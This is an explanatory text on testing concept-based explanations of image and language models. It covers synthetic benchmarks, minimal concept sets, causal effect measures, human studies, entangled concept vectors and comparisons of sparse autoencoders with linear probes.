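Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary network, but researchers can test a method on a task built to have a known one. Yeh and colleagues generated images containing up to 15 different shapes in random colours. Each shape appeared with probability one half, independently of the others. The network had to predict 15 labels that depended only on the first five shapes. A correct explanation should contain those five and leave out the other ten, even though all 15 vary equally from image to image.

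The researchers used each method to find five concepts and recruited 20 people to judge them. For each concept, participants saw the ten closest image parts and chose the shape those parts had in common. Each participant judged two methods, and each method had eight judges. In the table, "correct" is the average number of relevant shapes that participants identified, and "agreed" is the average number of answers that matched the most common answer.

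| Method | Correct, out of 5 | Agreed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

Five shapes chosen at random would include 1.67 relevant ones on average, so every method did better than chance. More important for testing, a method can score well on agreement and still miss relevant shapes. With ACE on image segments, people nearly always agreed about what a concept was, but they found only 2.75 of the five relevant shapes. Its other concepts were easy to name but either repeated a shape or were unrelated to the labels. If only agreement had been measured, ACE would have scored almost as high as the method that found all five.

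The task suits Yeh and colleagues' method, which looks for concepts that help to recover the network's predictions. PCA and k-means look for any pattern in the activations, so nothing in them favors the five relevant shapes. The shapes are also separate objects that appear independently, while concepts in photographs often overlap or occur together. Success on this task is therefore a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee that a method will find the right concepts in a network trained on photographs.

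### Minimal sets of concepts

A deletion test follows a single order, so it can miss groups of concepts that matter only together. Canizales and colleagues search for such groups directly. They adapt two definitions from formal explanation methods, which had mostly dealt with individual pixels or other raw inputs:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when one keeps them and erases all others.
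- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when one erases them and keeps all others.

A set of concepts is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. Suppose that "wheel" adds 4 points to the bus logit, "window" 3 and "road" 2, and that the rival class "truck" always scores 5.5. The network predicts "bus" with a logit of 9. The two abductive explanations are "wheel" with "window", which add up to 7, and "wheel" with "road", which add up to 6. Either pair is enough to keep the prediction, but "window" with "road" adds up to only 5, and no single concept is enough. The contrastive explanations are "wheel" alone, because erasing it leaves 5, and "window" with "road", because erasing both leaves 4.

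The sets directly show that the prediction depends on "wheel" while "window" and "road" can substitute for each other, which the list of contributions (4, 3 and 2) doesn't. Every abductive explanation also shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If a pair shared none, one could erase the whole contrastive set while keeping the whole abductive set, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same.

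One of the algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of set:

1. It starts by keeping nothing. The network no longer predicts "bus", so erasing all three concepts changes the prediction. The algorithm shrinks this set until it reaches "wheel".
2. Any abductive explanation must now include "wheel", so it tries keeping "wheel" alone. This fails, which shows that erasing "window" and "road" changes the prediction.
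3. It next tries "wheel" with "window", which shares a concept with both contrastive sets, and this preserves the prediction.
4. It tries the remaining candidate, "wheel" with "road", which also works. No other candidates are left.

Checking a single set can still take a lot of computation, because an abductive explanation, strictly defined, must preserve the prediction whichever of the other concepts are present. With 300 concepts, a set of two would require $2^{298}$ checks. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the prediction head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, it is enough to check the prediction once with all the other concepts erased.

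A concept that counts against the class can violate this assumption. Suppose the photograph also contains "rail track", which subtracts 1 point. "Wheel" and "road" still pass the single check with a score of 6, but restoring "rail track" lowers the score to 5, and the network predicts "truck". The guarantee applies only where the assumption holds, and Canizales and colleagues report evidence supporting the assumption for their models.

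The researchers applied the method to CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and vehicles and satellite images of land. The concept directions came from CLIP's text encoder, with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. For ResNet18 and VGG19, a learned linear map translated the activations into CLIP's space, and a second map translated the edited activations back. To erase concepts, they used SpLiCE, a new method that keeps the dot products with all other concepts fixed, and LEACE. LEACE changes the activations just enough that no linear classifier can detect the concept, but in the four cases they report in most detail, it was too slow to find any abductive explanations within the limits they set.

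Most images had many explanations. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that many images shared. In each of those four cases, at least one way of erasing concepts produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image, and the next best way usually needed no more than ten. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. When the researchers randomly split a group of images in half, the most frequent explanations in the two halves mostly overlapped, which is unlikely by chance with thousands of candidates.

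"Harbour" was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer. These sets would be a warning sign if the network really relies on the background. However, the new erasure method only changes the part of the activations that combinations of the concept directions can represent, so "harbour" is sufficient only together with the unchanged remainder. The remainder alone doesn't produce the prediction "ship", because the set is minimal, but it could still supply much of the score for "ship".

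Some of the most widely shared explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for fields of annual crops, and a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. CLIP may rely on something odd in these images, or the direction for "sausage" may respond to a long, rounded shape. An erasure test can't distinguish these cases, because it tests the direction and not its name. VGG19 had the largest share of implausible explanations, but Canizales and colleagues note that this may be due to the linear maps between the two spaces rather than how VGG19 makes its predictions.

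### Effects that bypass the named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the listed concepts are the only route from input to output, but the concepts present in the input may still not explain the prediction. For example, a bottleneck could detect that an aircraft is climbing while its output depends on the small values it assigns to concepts it classifies as absent. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the output passes through the concepts that are present.

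One test uses a model that controls a simulated aircraft following another. Two of four concepts apply in every situation: "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit", depending on whether the nose points ahead of or behind the other aircraft, and "climb" or "dive". The test compares similar situations whose labels differ in one respect, such as lead pursuit instead of lag pursuit. It starts with the concept values from one situation and replaces them with the other's one concept at a time, except that the two concepts whose labels differ are replaced together. It records how far each replacement moves the model's output and averages the results over every possible order, as in the Shapley value, so that they don't depend on any one order.

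If "dive" is labelled absent, switching its value between two situations without a dive should have no effect. Any effect means the explanation "lead pursuit and climb" leaves out part of the cause. The table shows the share of the total effect that passes through the concepts labelled present. CW-Net is an earlier method that adds a layer of concept scores to an existing network, and CCW-Net is Rountree and colleagues' version. The last column is the share expected if all concepts had equal effects.

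| Task | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Effect through present concepts (%) | Equal effects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 91.2 and 98.2 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 95.7 and 99.3 | 94.5 | 50 |
| Driving game | CW-Net | 90.0 | 33.1 | 33 |
| Driving game | CCW-Net | 92.6 | 89.8 | 33 |
| Bird species | Concept bottleneck | 97.7 | 41.6 | 6 |
| Bird species | CCW-Net | 99.6 | 91.3 | 6 |

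CW-Net identified the aircraft's manoeuvres accurately, but its decisions depended as much on the absent concepts as on the present ones, so its explanations would be wrong even though they looked right. The bird bottleneck did better than its 41.6% suggests. An image has only about 7 of the 112 attributes on average, so equal effects would give just 6%. The bird test also works differently, by setting each concept to "absent" in turn. In CCW-Net, an absent concept already has a value close to zero, so setting it to "absent" changes little by design.

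CCW-Net represents each concept by a vector (or, in the driving and bird tests above, by a single number) that shrinks towards zero when the concept is absent. For the aircraft and the driving game, the researchers also trained it to have three properties. If $h(0)$ is the output with all concepts at zero and $\Delta_j$ is the change from adding concept $j$ alone, they are:

- Sufficiency: $h(0)$ plus the $\Delta_j$ of the present concepts equals the correct output.
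- Independence: the $\Delta_j$ of all concepts add up to the total change from $h(0)$. This is attribution completeness under the insertion rule.
- Necessity: switching on a concept that is labelled absent doesn't change the output.

The last requirement is unusual. A concept is normally called necessary if removing it changes the output, as in a contrastive explanation. One would also expect a zebra classifier to respond if "stripes" were switched on for a horse. The training helped only moderately, raising the share from 88.1% to 94.5% for the aircraft and from 87.5% to 89.8% for the driving game. Most of the improvement over CW-Net came from the architecture. In the driving game, CCW-Net imitated the original controller less accurately than CW-Net, with an error of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015, although both could complete the track.

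In a more revealing test, Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept that should have no effect on the output. In a smaller version of the aircraft model without the three training goals, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, even though the model still identified the real concepts with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.4% and its control error was no higher than before. With the training goals, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, still above the 20% that an equal split among five concepts would give. With the same goals, its share was 36.2% in a larger aircraft model and 34.6% in the driving game. The training goals therefore made a large difference, but none of these models passed the placebo test.

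Incorrect labels also caused an error that accuracy did not reveal. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels for the aircraft, concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.4% to 96.2% for the pursuit concepts. But the share of the effect that passed through the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%.

These measurements apply to the wrapper, a new model trained to imitate the original. To learn about the original network, one has to intervene in it, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped the Texas features for California ones.

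### Asking people which explanation is better

Zhou and colleagues showed crowdworkers two explanations of the same decision by the same network. They attributed one to "Robot A" and the other to "Robot B" and asked which robot was more reasonable, on a five-point scale. They collected 200 ratings for each network and pair of methods, from at least 40 workers. On average, workers rated Interpretable Basis Decomposition as more reasonable than single heatmaps and explanations made from individual neurons, for all the networks tested.

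One worker preferred an explanation because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room". The worker was judging what locker rooms usually contain and could not know which of those items the network used. Similarly, changing the "airplane" label in VGG16's crosswalk explanation to "road" would make the explanation seem more reasonable, even if the original label were correct. The workers also saw at most four heatmaps per explanation, which do not show that, on average, most of ResNet50's score is residual.

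A second experiment came closer to testing the network. Workers used explanations produced by the same method to compare two different networks that had made the same decision. With Interpretable Basis Decomposition, they rated ResNet50 as more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, which matches the networks' general quality. As a control, the researchers included a mirrored copy of ResNet50, which workers rated roughly equal to the original.

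This suggests that the explanations carry some information about the networks. But the concept classifiers were also more accurate for ResNet50 than for AlexNet. Better classifiers produce fewer odd labels, so workers might have noticed better labels rather than better decisions.

Other tests, such as the matching task of Grobrügge and colleagues and the odd-one-out task for CRAFT, measure only whether people can recognise the concepts. They would detect unrecognisable concepts but not clear concepts that the network does not use, such as many of ACE's concepts in the synthetic task.

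### Asking people to predict the model

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Colin and colleagues introduced a protocol for this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), and Fel and colleagues used it to evaluate CRAFT. Participants study a small set of images along with the network's predictions and the explanations, then predict the network's answers for new images. They have to match the network's answer even when it is wrong, so recognizing what an image shows isn't enough.

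The comparison with people who receive no explanations is essential because participants can learn a lot from the images and predictions alone. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations did better than those who saw none for the huskies and wolves and for the fossil leaves, but not for the two species of fox.

The explanation may have been correct even though it failed with the foxes. The network may have used differences in fur or shape that people could not recognise even when the explanation pointed to them. A failed prediction test shows that an explanation was not useful to the participants, but the explanation could have been either false or hard to understand. Erasing the concepts from the activations would help to show which.

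Human studies are slow, and comparing many methods on many networks requires many participants. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) uses language models in place of the participants. This makes large comparisons practical, but it measures how useful an explanation is to a language model, which could understand a list of words that confuses people, or the reverse. A language model could also guess the right answer from its own knowledge of the subject, so this version also needs a comparison condition without explanations.

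### Which false explanations get through

Suppose a network classifies an animal as a wolf whenever there is snow in the picture, but the explanation attributes the prediction to "pointed ears". Either the direction with that label does respond to ears but the network doesn't use it, or the direction responds to snow and has the wrong label. The table shows the expected result of each test.

| Test | Ears direction, unused by the network | Snow direction, misnamed "ears" |
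|---|---|---|
| Rating how reasonable it looks | Passes | Passes |
| Deleting or erasing the concept in the activations | Fails | Passes |
| Combining crops that match the concept | Fails | Passes |
| Adding or removing ears in the image | Fails | Fails |
| Predicting the network's answers | Fails on suitable images | Fails on suitable images |

Tests on the activations can reject a concept that the network doesn't use, but they can't show whether the concept is named correctly. To detect a wrong name, a test has to involve the property it refers to, for example by editing the image or by having people use the name to make predictions. Planted concepts allow both checks, but only in a network built for the purpose.

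The choice of images can decide the outcome of a prediction test. Suppose a network labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky, but someone wrongly believes that it uses the ears. If 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies stand in snow, a person who correctly identifies each species by its ears will predict the network's output 95% of the time. If half of each species stand in snow, the same person will be right only 50% of the time.

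## When do several concepts explain more than one direction does?

Testing a concept alone can give a different answer about a network than fitting it together with other concepts, even when both calculations are correct. Suppose an image classifier represents "triangle" along $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and "red" along $c_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the class "warning sign" has the weights $w = (1, 0)$. With a linear head, the logit's sensitivity to a concept is the dot product of $w$ with the concept's direction. The sensitivity is 1 for "triangle" and 0.8 for "red", so both concepts seem to matter.

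A joint fit, as in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of the two directions:

$$(1, 0) = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0 \cdot (0.8, 0.6).$$

"Red" now gets a coefficient of 0. If the dictionary doesn't include "triangle", the best fit gives "red" a coefficient of 0.8 and leaves the residual $(0.36, -0.48)$, which has length 0.6.

The sensitivity of 0.8 is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along $c_2$, and it doesn't depend on which other concepts the analyst considers. The coefficient shows how the class weights divide among the concepts in one dictionary, so it can change when the dictionary does.

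Which number better describes the effect of redness depends on why the two directions overlap. If painting a sign red moves its activations by $(0.8, 0.6)$, the logit rises by 0.8 and the coefficient of 0 is misleading. But the vector for "red" may tilt towards "triangle" only because most of the red examples were triangles. If painting the sign red moves its activations by $(0, 1)$ instead, redness has no effect on the logit and 0 is the better number. Telling these cases apart requires changing the colour in the image while keeping the shape fixed.

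In the example, "red" alone gets $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ on the weight-based completeness score of Vielhaben and colleagues, and adding "triangle" raises this to 1. "Triangle" alone already scores 1, so adding "red" gains nothing. High sensitivities don't show whether a concept adds anything to the others. Yeh and colleagues warn that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be insufficient to explain a model's predictions. In the extreme case, ten copies of "red" would each have a sensitivity of 0.8 but together cover only 64% of the weights.

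### Entangled concept vectors

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this kind of overlap. They generated images of simple objects with different shapes, colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of properties was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

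The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors trained for the same concept. The vector for "red" also tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green", because an object can have only one colour. Moving activations along the "red" vector therefore adds red and removes blue and green, so a TCAV score for "red" mixes these effects.

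Nicolson and colleagues then used TCAV to test the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had high scores too. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, so the researchers think it probably did not use colour and call the score for "red" misleading.

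They are probably right, but the accuracy doesn't prove it. Every red object in the second dataset was a triangle, so a network could have used redness as extra evidence without making a mistake. Pictures of striped red squares would be a better test, because a network that relied on redness might mistake them for triangles.

A joint fit can separate the two concepts in the second network, but it would be unreliable in the third, where the vectors nearly coincide. Suppose that "triangle" is $(1, 0)$ and "red" is roughly $(0.995, 0.1)$. The class weights $(1, 0)$ give "triangle" a coefficient of 1 and "red" a coefficient of 0. Changing the weights slightly, to $(1, 0.05)$, moves half of the credit to "red", so that each concept gets about 0.5. It is then safer to report one concept, "red triangle", than to divide the credit between two.

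Nicolson and colleagues found a less obvious form of entanglement in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They trained classifiers to find vectors for clinical features that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time when the negative examples were random images, but 60–75% of the time when the negative examples were images in which the experts had marked the feature as absent.

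But with the better classifiers, vectors with opposite meanings were now often the most similar to each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures", for example, had a positive cosine (0.11) only with the vector for "irregular vascular structures". This is probably because both classifiers had the same negative examples, so each vector partly represented the presence of any vascular structure. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores. Yet the scores would have been easy to believe, because many of them agreed across layers and made the network appear to reason like a medical expert.

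### Making the directions perpendicular

One remedy is to train all the concept vectors together and penalise any overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, do this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \alpha\, \|CC^\top - I\|^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, and the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between them. The second term is therefore zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The first term keeps each vector pointing from examples without the concept to examples with it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $\alpha$ is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer match their concepts.

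The researchers applied this to 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties often occur together. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. Some concepts, such as "pale skin", became easier to detect, while others, such as "young", became harder.

The new vectors also changed the explanations. In heatmaps for the original vectors, the necktie region counted against "blond hair", and the hair counted against "necktie", because the two seldom appeared together in the data. These negative regions largely disappeared after training. The researchers then added each "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation of a face. The original vector added a necktie but also features such as a mustache or eyeglasses, while the perpendicular one added the necktie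 with little other change. The researchers illustrate this with selected faces, so it is hard to say how often it works.

Their experiment on shortcuts is more informative because they planted the shortcut themselves. They added a timestamp to 40% of the images labelled "blond" and to 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. A VGG16 network trained on these images learned to rely on the timestamp, and its accuracy dropped when every test image had one.

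To correct the network, the researchers removed the timestamp direction from its activations. Removing the original vector slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but sharply reduced it on clean images, because this also removed useful information. When they removed the perpendicular vector instead, the network did well on both. The intervention used only one direction, but finding a good one required vectors for 41 other concepts, including the white box. Someone who didn't know about the box could not have separated it from the timestamp in this way.

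Perpendicular vectors are not necessarily correct. In the warning-sign example, keeping "triangle" fixed and turning "red" until the two are perpendicular gives "red" the direction $(0, 1)$ and a sensitivity of 0. Turning both vectors by equal amounts gives "red" the direction $(0.45, 0.89)$ and a sensitivity of 0.45. If the network encodes redness along $(0.8, 0.6)$, both results are wrong. Erogullari and colleagues check how well their vectors detect the concepts, but this would not reveal the error, because a direction that detects a concept well can differ from the one that encodes it.

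Removal tests by Vielhaben and colleagues showed that an explanation can go wrong when it forces apart concepts that overlap in the network. Orthogonalisation is therefore better suited to overlap caused by the choice of examples than to overlap in how the network encodes the concepts. It also requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, so it can't be used with most sparse autoencoders.

### The case for single directions

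Sparse autoencoders are designed to describe activations with many concepts at once. In 2025, three groups compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks and found that the simpler methods performed better.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could detect a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a text and steer a language model to express it in its answers. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope's autoencoder features. For each concept, the simpler methods learned from 144 short texts, half of them positive examples written by a language model. The test texts included difficult negatives that used related words in a different sense.

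For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer with a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
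|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The difference of averages beat the labelled autoencoder features at detection by a wide margin, but using the training texts instead of the labels to choose the feature closed about 90% of the gap. The autoencoder usually contained a suitable feature, but the automatic labels identified the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection task is also fairly superficial, since a classifier that only counted words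 scored 0.914.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, which fits the difference between detecting a concept and encoding it. Using the training texts to choose autoencoder features didn't improve steering either. The difference of averages steered better than the autoencoders, but both were much less effective than prompting.

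*AxBench* used one autoencoder feature for each concept, so it compares two ways of finding a single direction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of features on 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard ones that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly.

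To keep the comparison fair, they chose methods without using the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test result, first with only the standard classifiers available and then with the autoencoder classifiers added. Under normal conditions, they ended up picking an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard classifiers alone.

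The autoencoders gave no average improvement when the researchers trained classifiers on as few as two examples, or on very unequal numbers of positive and negative ones. They had expected autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier with few examples should benefit from a short list of meaningful features. When the researchers mislabeled up to half of the training examples, or tested on different kinds of text, ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder classifier.

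Overall, the autoencoder classifiers beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder classifiers could use features from every token in a text while the standard classifiers still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also use every token, so most of the earlier improvement had come from the extra tokens.

A feature's label can be reasonable and still fail. One feature, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

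At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that differed from the training data. Sparse autoencoders again did worse than linear probes, which the researchers say are very effective and take little compute. Because of this and parallel work, they deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. The safety task was realistic, but the result concerns a property the researchers had already named and could label.

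### What these tests leave open

More recent results have not settled the dispute. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) applied a better way of choosing and labelling autoencoder features to *AxBench*. They report steering results close to LoRA's, which suggests that the original test underestimated the autoencoders. But their full method uses supervision, so it loses some of the advantage of learning features without labelled examples. It also still looks for a feature that matches a known concept.

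Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether autoencoders find the right features. Their autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, autoencoders recovered most of the features almost every time. How well an autoencoder does on synthetic data therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers construct the data, and it is unclear which data is closer to a real language model.

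The strongest reply to the negative results is that dictionaries have uses other than detecting known properties. A linear probe for harmful intent needs examples of harmful intent, so it can't reveal a property that nobody has considered. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a property in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, where one of the most useful dictionary features responded mainly to full stops. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could use the final character to help tell them apart without learning anything about writing style.

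Even here, a simple method worked almost as well. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Examining what a single direction responds to can therefore expose an unexpected shortcut. But the researchers acknowledge that this reveals only the most important broad pattern, while a dictionary can separate several patterns of different importance.

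They also used one autoencoder feature to find errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature often marked a sentence as ungrammatical when the dataset's label was "grammatical", and the sentence usually did contain a mistake. An ordinary classifier found many of the same errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the classifier had learned from those labels. This result favours the autoencoder, but the useful explanation was again a single direction.

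A second reply is that detecting a concept doesn't show how much it contributed to a prediction. None of the three negative results measures how well a method divides a score among concepts, so they leave open whether single directions would do this better and whether autoencoders do it well.

### Which approach suits which task

A single labelled direction is usually the better choice for checking one suspected concept. It produces one number and can be very cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than \$0.00006 for each generated example, so the 144 texts for one concept cost less than a cent. Medical images don't offer the same savings, because experts have to label them and a language model can't generate new ones.

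A single concept direction still needs checking, because the concept's measured influence can vary between layers. Nicolson and colleagues measured how well TCAV scores from different layers agreed about a concept's influence, on a scale from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all layers in agreement). The average for a ResNet-50 was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. They recommend testing several layers and comparing the concept's vector with those of related concepts. Explaining the influence of one concept may therefore require vectors for a few others, but not a full dictionary.

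A dictionary's clearest advantage is that it can find concepts nobody suspected. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that supervised methods require someone to guess the concept and then pay for labels. Yeh and colleagues add that concepts chosen by people can encode confirmation bias. Discovering concepts with a dictionary requires no labelled examples, but the results still have to be named, and the names can be badly wrong. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

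Autoencoders trained on the same data can find different concepts, so missing a concept in one run is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Wu and colleagues note that dictionaries and directions trained on examples can complement each other. One could use a dictionary to find a candidate concept, then collect examples of it and train a separate direction to check whether the finding holds.

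Explaining one error usually requires several concepts, because the wrong class has to beat the right one. Suppose that a network mistakes a lake for pasture, with a logit of 7 for "pasture" and 6 for "lake". The explanation should divide the difference of 1 between the two logits, which for a linear head means using the difference between the two classes' weights. An invented example might look like this:

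- green colour: +3
- flat texture: +1
- shoreline: −2
- residual: −1

Testing colour alone would show that it favours "pasture" by 3 points, more than the margin. This is enough if the goal is only to find something that would reverse the decision. The full list also shows that the shoreline favoured "lake", but not strongly enough to change the decision. It also shows a residual as large as the margin, which is a reason to look for a missing concept before trusting the explanation. A longer dictionary might reduce the residual, but each added concept needs a reliable name and makes the list harder to read.

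A single direction is convenient for interventions when the unwanted property is known and can be separated from related properties, as with the timestamp. When the property is spread over many features, removing one direction may not be enough. Marks and colleagues removed 55 features to make their profession classifier rely less on gender. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among the few cases where autoencoders have helped with a practical task, but note that each of those studies examined a single example.

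A prompt may be a better first choice than one direction or several for steering a language model's style or subject. In *AxBench*, an instruction in the prompt worked better than any direction, and pushing the activations further along a direction always made the model follow its instructions less well. Directions are more useful for things a prompt can't do, such as removing a concept inside the network to test whether a prediction depends on it.
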